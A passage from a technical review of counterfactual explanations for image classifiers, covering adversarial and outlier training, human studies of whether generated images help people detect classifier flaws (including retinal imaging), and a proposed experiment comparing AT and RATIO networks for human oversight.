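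$$L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_{\text{div}}\,L_{\text{div}}+\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\,L_{\text{reg}}$$

The first is the usual classification loss. The second compares the energy of finished counterfactuals with that of real examples from the target class, which trains the model to distinguish the two until the search produces realistic counterfactuals. The third reuses unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples, and the last keeps the energies from growing too large. Dual Adversarial Training also contrasts real images with the results of a search, but its search starts from outliers.

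Counterfactual training can also protect features that people cannot change. In a synthetic loan example with debt and age as the two features, it made the model less sensitive to age, so its counterfactuals depended more on debt. Across the experiments, it reduced implausibility by up to 90%, and when features were protected, the change needed to reach a valid counterfactual was 19% smaller on average. It also made models more robust to adversarial examples.

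The 90% is a best case, and the loan example is much simpler than a photograph. The approach also cannot explain a classifier that is already in use. But its counterfactuals come from a plain gradient search, so no generator or guide can add features that the classifier ignores.

### Separating the classifier from the generator

Supporters of generative methods argue that an explanation made of invisible noise is useless. An image-space search avoids outside influence, but on an ordinary network it finds only noise. Väth and colleagues see some value even in this failure, because a tiny, meaningless change that alters the decision shows users that the classifier relies partly on features that do not define the class, and that they should trust it less. A generator that replaces the noise with a meaningful feature, such as pointed ears, would conceal this weakness. However, as with other meaningless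 counterfactuals, the noise may play no part in decisions on ordinary photographs.

One can measure the generator's contribution by keeping the photographs, targets, generator, guide and random seeds fixed and changing only the classifier. If the classifier has random weights, any recognisable feature of the target class must come from elsewhere. Väth and colleagues did this for DVCE. DiG-IN would probably do badly on the same test, because its caption contains the target's name whatever the classifier has learned. ACE and FiRe have neither a caption nor a guide, so they would probably add few class features, much like DVCE without its guide.

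The random network cannot show whether a method leaves out features that a classifier uses. To test for that, one could train two otherwise identical classifiers, one on images where a faint texture always accompanies one class and the other on images where the texture is equally common in all classes. A faithful method should add the texture only when explaining the first classifier, but ACE's filter might erase it in both cases. FiRe's success with pacemakers does not show that it would reveal a faint texture, since a pacemaker is a large, distinct object that a generator can easily draw or remove.

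## Testing whether the images help people judge a classifier

People can oversee a classifier only if they can predict its errors, find the wrong features it relies on and decide when to step in. Robust accuracy, FID and ratings of realism measure none of these abilities. For instance, the 18 people who compared l1, l1.5 and l2 counterfactuals judged how the images looked, but nobody asked them to predict what the network would do with another photograph.

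Counterfactual images improve oversight only if the changes alter what people see, people learn from them how the classifier decides, and they then make better decisions about its answers. Each condition needs its own test, because meeting one doesn't guarantee the next. A viewer may see a cat appear in a photograph of a dog without learning anything about the classifier's mistakes. Someone who knows that a classifier associates watermarks with apples may still accept its answer when in a hurry.

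### Whether people see the changes

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people altered photographs without telling them the target class. They altered the photographs using ResNet50 networks, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with l2 radii of 1, 3 and 10. Some changes only pushed a photograph away from its correct class, while others pushed it towards a chosen class. On an online job platform, 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet, such as dog, bird or crab.

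Most of the results use a perturbation budget of 30. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, shifts each colour value by about 20 of 256 brightness levels. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in the same units as the budget, and random changes of up to 30 hardly affect human recognition.

With the radius-3 network as the guide, participants no longer named the original class in about 90% of answers at this budget. When the search had a target class, participants chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes guided by the ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending the photograph with a real picture of the target class, within the same budget, did not work either. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the change, which comes from the robust network.

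The change to an image had to be about twice as large for people's answers to shift as often as those of a second robust network of the same type. So in a series of counterfactuals with increasing budgets, the classifier's decision will often change before most viewers see the new class.

Gaziv and colleagues also varied the starting images:

| Starting image | Target class chosen (%) |
|---|---|
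| Photographs from the usual test set | 60 |
| Photographs of the same classes from another source | 51 |
| Arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media | 55 |
| Noise | 70 |

The figure for noise is less impressive than it looks because participants had to pick one of nine classes, and noise contains no original object to distract them from the target. A faint hint of the target class may be enough for them to pick it. The images made from noise were often unconvincing for some classes.

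None of these networks was trained on outliers, so the results for arbitrary pictures and noise show that adversarial training alone can add features people recognise, even to images far from the inliers. The results do not show how confident the networks were before those features became visible, which is where RATIO and AT differ most.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) asked the opposite question, whether people also treat two images as the same when a network does. They started from noise and changed it until the activations in one layer of the network matched those for a real photograph. The resulting image, called a model metamer, also matches the photograph's activations in every later layer. About 20 people in each experiment sorted metamers into 16 categories.

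People recognised metamers from the last layers of ordinary networks at close to chance, although the networks classified them correctly. Adversarial training made the metamers clearly more recognisable, but training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Late-layer metamers from robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs, and the test probably overstates how recognisable they are, because people chose from only 16 options.

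More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73 across 26 networks, but this mainly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31, which is not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two networks that changes in architecture had made similarly robust, and one had much more recognisable metamers than the other. This agrees with the earlier finding that robust accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of counterfactuals.

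The two experiments are compatible because a counterfactual can show a feature that is enough to change the decision, while a metamer shows how much of an ordinary picture can be lost without changing the network's response. Someone who has seen a robust network add convincing cat ears to a picture of a dog could still wrongly predict which other images it will classify as cats. Feather and colleagues describe no outlier training for their networks, so their experiment doesn't show whether RATIO would make metamers more recognisable.

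### Whether people learn how the classifier decides

*L-WISE* (2024) used a robust network to teach people unfamiliar image categories. The network estimated how hard each training image was and enhanced the image's class features. Participants began with easy, strongly enhanced images and moved on to harder ones with weaker enhancement. They needed less training time and classified unaltered test images more accurately. This is good evidence that the features are useful to people, but someone who has learned a category well may still not know when the classifier gets it wrong.

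Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested people's knowledge of the classifier itself. They built a dataset of two kinds of invented animal made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. Some animals have ambiguous leg positions, and for these, colour helps to predict the class. The shape of the blocks also correlates with the class, but it doesn't help with these animals. Background and posture are unrelated to the class.

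The classifier was an invertible network, which turns an image into a list of features and can turn any such list back into an image. To make a counterfactual, Sixt and colleagues moved the features in the direction that raises one class's score and converted the result back into an image. This produces visible changes without a separate generator or a robust gradient. The paper describes neither adversarial nor outlier training, so the study tests counterfactuals as a form of explanation but does not test those produced by robust classifiers.

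The comparison that makes the study valuable is a very simple one. Participants in the baseline group saw 50 ordinary images in a grid, sorted by the classifier's score. A third group saw concept-based explanations, which highlight image regions associated with automatically discovered patterns. Everyone then rated five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. After exclusions, 192 of the 240 participants remained. The percentages of correct answers for the grid and the counterfactuals were:

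| Attribute | Correct answer | Image grid | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9 | 100.0 |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 59.2 | 82.3 |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0 | 90.3 |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8 | 79.0 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| All five | | 80.8 | 84.5 |

The overall difference was not statistically significant. People shown concept-based explanations did much worse, answering 32.2% correctly when guessing would give 50%. Counterfactuals did help people find the colour bias, which many missed in the grid because it affects only some of the images. But the counterfactuals also led some people to suspect the background.

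The counterfactuals changed the background very slightly, by an average of 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.440 for colour. In their written answers, 21 of the 62 people in this group mentioned this change, and 12 of those 21 concluded that it mattered, which would account for nearly all of the 13 wrong answers. Their conclusion had some basis, because changing only the background flipped 2.6% of the classifier's predictions, not far below the 3.9% for block shape, although the direction of the effect was random.

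Viewers seem likely to make the same mistake with l2 counterfactuals from robust networks. These tend to alter the whole scene, so viewers cannot easily tell which changes raised the classifier's confidence and which only accompanied them. Sixt and colleagues' result is a reason to prefer searches that concentrate the change, and to test a suspected feature separately.

Finding a flaw is harder when nobody supplies a list of attributes. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 flaws in an ImageNet ResNet50 and tested which methods helped people discover them. Four were patches, such as a smiley face that made the network predict "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as a jaguar pattern over the whole image, and four were natural objects, such as a fork that made it predict "cicada". Casper and colleagues planted each flaw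 by mislabeling some of the training images, about 1 in 3,000 for each patch or style and 1 in 1,500 for each object.

They then used nine methods, none of which needs examples of the flaw, to generate or assemble images that push the network towards a chosen class. For each method, 100 people saw the images and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. Another 100 people did the same with the images from all nine methods combined, for 1,000 people in total.

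On average, no single method led to the correct choice more than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The best methods included ones that used an image generator to design patches that work in many different photographs. Combining all the methods did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method succeeded in revealing the styles. Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch, and most struggled to mark its location better than a simple edge detector.

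This test was easy in one respect, because participants chose from a list of possible answers, whereas the people who found the watermark on green apples had no such list. Planted flaws also tend to be unusually strong associations, so real ones may be harder to find. Casper and colleagues add that failing on 12 flaws with one style of question doesn't show that a method has no value.

The network was a standard ResNet50, and the paper describes neither adversarial nor outlier training for it. Gradients from a robust network might have produced a clearer fork, or a better cicada with no fork. Running the benchmark on an AT network and a RATIO network with the same planted flaws could show which.

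More recent studies have not filled the gap. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which participants see five images with the classifier's answers, then predict its answers for seven new ones. One scenario uses photographs of huskies and wolves chosen to bias the model. Some participants get an explanation during training, some get none, and a control group gets maps of eye-catching regions unrelated to the classifier. In one comparison, the control group predicted worse than people who had no explanation. A misleading counterfactual could also make predictions worse, especially if it looks convincing.

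*DEXTER* (2025) combines a diffusion model with written reports on a classifier's biases. In its user study, 100 online workers judged whether generated images matched the regions a classifier attended to. They also rated from 1 to 5 how well the reports reflected the presence or absence of a gender bias. Because the bias was named in the question, the ratings can't show whether the workers would have found it themselves. Neither study compares classifiers with and without an outlier term.

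### Whether people make better decisions

Knowing that a classifier makes mistakes helps only if people can separate those mistakes from its correct answers. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy, $c$ the share of its errors that a person corrects, and $r$ the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly changes. The accuracy after review is

$$a(1-r)+(1-a)c$$

Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time and the person corrects half of its errors. If they also change 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones, accuracy rises only to 90.5%. If they change 10%, it falls to 86%. An explanation can therefore do harm by making people suspicious of every answer. It can also do harm by making them trust every answer, because they then correct fewer errors.

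Retinal imaging seems a good place to test this, since ophthalmologists already grade retinal images. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Its signs include small bleeds and fatty deposits, which are visible in fundus photographs (photographs of the back of the eye).

In *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2022) tried to obtain useful counterfactuals without giving up accuracy. They averaged the confidences of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. Accuracy is measured on the main dataset, and robust accuracy is for a small l2 budget of 0.1. Overlap is measured on 41 other photographs in which lesions were marked by hand. It compares those lesions with the pixels that changed most in the counterfactual, and a score of 1 would be a perfect match.

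| Network | Accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Overlap with lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5 | 15.2 | 0.07 |
| Robust | 78.4 | 66.6 | 0.13 |
| Average of the two | 89.7 | 19.4 | 0.13 |

The averaged classifier is as accurate as the ordinary network, and its changes overlap with the lesions as much as the robust network's do. But the accuracy may come from the ordinary network and the overlap from the robust one. Suppose both networks start with a confidence of 0.05 in "diseased". An almost invisible change can raise the ordinary network's confidence to 1.00, which brings the average to about 0.53 and changes the decision. After that, only the robust network can raise the average, so the visible lesions probably come mainly from it. The low robust accuracy of the average is consistent with this explanation. The changed image may therefore do little to explain why the ordinary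 network, the more accurate of the two, made its decision.

Two standard saliency methods scored slightly higher than the counterfactuals for overlap, at 0.15 and 0.14 on the averaged classifier. Counterfactuals have the advantage that they can show a gradual change from healthy to diseased. Those going from diseased to healthy often looked unnatural, because the search covered lesions with invented blood vessels. No clinician took part in the evaluation. The robust network's training loss included a term for perturbed inliers but none for outliers.

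In *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023) addressed the unnatural appearance with the diffusion method DVCE, in which a robust network guides the explanation of an ordinary one. The robust network's training loss again had no outlier term. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw two real fundus photographs and one counterfactual for up to 20 seconds and tried to pick the generated image. They picked correctly in 36.3% of cases with the diffusion method, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. With the older image-space search, the ophthalmologists identified the counterfactual 90.4% of the time.

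The method worked less well for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces cross-sections of the retina. When a counterfactual turned a diseased scan into a healthy one, ophthalmologists identified it 66.7% of the time. The diffusion model filled in the damaged tissue but did not restore the normal thickness of the layers.

A counterfactual can look real without showing the disease, so Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, added a grading test. Five ophthalmologists judged whether 20 real photographs and 20 counterfactuals showed retinopathy serious enough for a referral. They graded 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the counterfactuals correctly. For a counterfactual, the correct grade was the class the search had aimed for.

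The difference is not statistically significant, but the test was too small to show that the two kinds of image are equivalent. If the figure for real images stays at 81%, the confidence interval allows anything from about 64% to 88% for the counterfactuals. The study also used only counterfactuals that more than five people had mistaken for real photographs in the earlier test, so typical ones may do worse. Some of the study's authors took part as participants.

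The method also worked poorly for advanced disease. For the two most serious of five grades, the counterfactuals usually had only a few scattered bleeds, and the ordinary classifier's confidence in the target grade fell below 0.25. Ilanchezian and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of images of these grades in the training data.

These experiments show that clinicians see the intended disease in the changed images. Gaziv and colleagues tested the same claim, but not with specialists and medical images. The ophthalmologists did not review the classifier's answers, predict its errors or decide whether to overrule it. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest using the images to teach patients and medical staff, and also mention checking classifiers for shortcuts such as hospital logos. They think using the images to support individual diagnoses would be difficult for now, partly because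 each image takes 1.14 minutes on average.

*Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays*, a 2026 study of diagnostic learning, also emphasises teaching. Participants see a real chest X-ray and choose between two generated X-rays of the same patient with different conditions. The task is about recognising disease, so it would not show whether participants had learned to recognise a classifier's mistakes.

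*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, a 2025 study of early retinopathy, has a better design for measuring decisions. Six ophthalmologists graded photographs first without help, then with the model's answer and confidence, and finally with boxes around the regions that contributed most to the answer. Comparing the last two conditions separates the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of a second opinion. The same comparison would work for counterfactuals, although this study did not use them.

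Many medical studies do not separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the AI's answers. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, found 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions. Of these, 23 reported better diagnosis and four found no significant change. In one of the 23, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations, so the AI's answers alone could account for some or all of the gain. The review also found that explanations raised trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, but more trust improves decisions only when the classifier is right.

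### Low confidence as a reason to call a person

Outlier training might help people oversee a classifier even without counterfactual images. If the classifier has low confidence on images that belong to none of its classes, a simple rule can send those images to a person. RATIO should make the rule harder to defeat, because its confidence stays lower than an AT network's when an attack alters an outlier.

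The amount of work the rule creates depends on how rare outliers are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are outliers and the threshold catches 95 of them. At the false-alarm rates that Hendrycks and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network would send about 3,550 images to a person, and one trained with outlier exposure would send about 1,040. Outlier exposure removes most of the false alarms, but more than nine in ten of the images sent are still inliers. People who rarely find anything wrong may stop looking carefully.

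A single confidence value also doesn't show why the classifier is uncertain. With ten classes, a confidence of 0.55 in "dog" could come with 0.41 in "cat", which suggests an ambiguous animal. It could also come with 0.05 in each of the other nine classes, which suggests that the image may be an outlier. Seeing all ten confidences would help a person decide whether to choose between two classes or reject them all. A counterfactual might also help by showing how small a change would make the classifier predict "cat".

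The rule cannot catch errors that the classifier makes with high confidence, such as labelling an empty bird feeder as a hummingbird. Counterfactuals could help most in these cases, because they can reveal the spurious feature that the classifier relied on.

The retinal studies do not test the rule, and their data would be less likely to show its value if they did. Boreiko and colleagues removed poor-quality photographs from their main dataset, and Ilanchezian and colleagues kept only fundus photographs rated good or excellent. In a clinic, blurred images and diseases that are not among the classifier's classes are some of the cases a person would most need to see.

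### An experiment on the outlier term

No study described here tested whether outlier training improves oversight. Testing this would require at least two networks, one trained with AT and one with RATIO, with the same design, inlier radius and training images apart from the outliers. They would also need similar accuracy and calibrated confidences. A third network, trained on unperturbed outliers by setting $\epsilon_o$ to zero, would show whether the search around each outlier matters.

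Each network would contain the same planted flaws, such as the fork used by Casper and colleagues. Inserting the fork into test images would show whether the networks rely on it to a similar degree. The training outliers should not contain forks, because RATIO could then train the network not to rely on them, leaving participants with less to find.

For each network, one group of participants would see the classifier's answers and confidences with a grid of ordinary examples, as in Sixt and colleagues' baseline. A second group would also see counterfactuals at several budgets. A control group would see counterfactuals from a different network, to check whether people learn from the images or simply find them persuasive.

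All participants would name what they see in some of the changed images without knowing the target, describe any wrong feature in their own words before seeing a list, and predict the classifier's answers on new photographs. Finally, they would accept or reject its answers on a mixture of ordinary inliers, images with a planted feature, and outliers from a source that neither network had seen. The analysis should report missed errors and wrongly rejected answers separately, because averaging them can hide a change in either.

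Comparing the groups would show how the outlier term helps, if it does. The following percentages are invented. They give the share of the classifier's errors that participants catch, assuming that participants wrongly reject equally few correct answers in every group.

| Possible finding | AT, no counterfactuals | AT, counterfactuals | RATIO, no counterfactuals | RATIO, counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
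| Better confidences help | 50 | 55 | 65 | 70 |
| Better images help | 50 | 55 | 50 | 70 |
| Images make people too trusting | 50 | 40 | 65 | 55 |

In the first case, RATIO's advantage is 15 points with or without counterfactuals, so it must come from the confidences. In the second, the advantage appears only when people see the counterfactuals. In the third, RATIO is still the better classifier to supervise, but people supervise it less well when they see its counterfactuals.

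The study would have to be large. If 60% of people find a flaw with one network and 70% with the other, it would need about 350 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Sixt and colleagues' two main groups had 62 and 71 people. Showing that a ten-point advantage appears only with counterfactuals would take about 700 people in each of four groups, though asking each person about several flaws would reduce the number needed.
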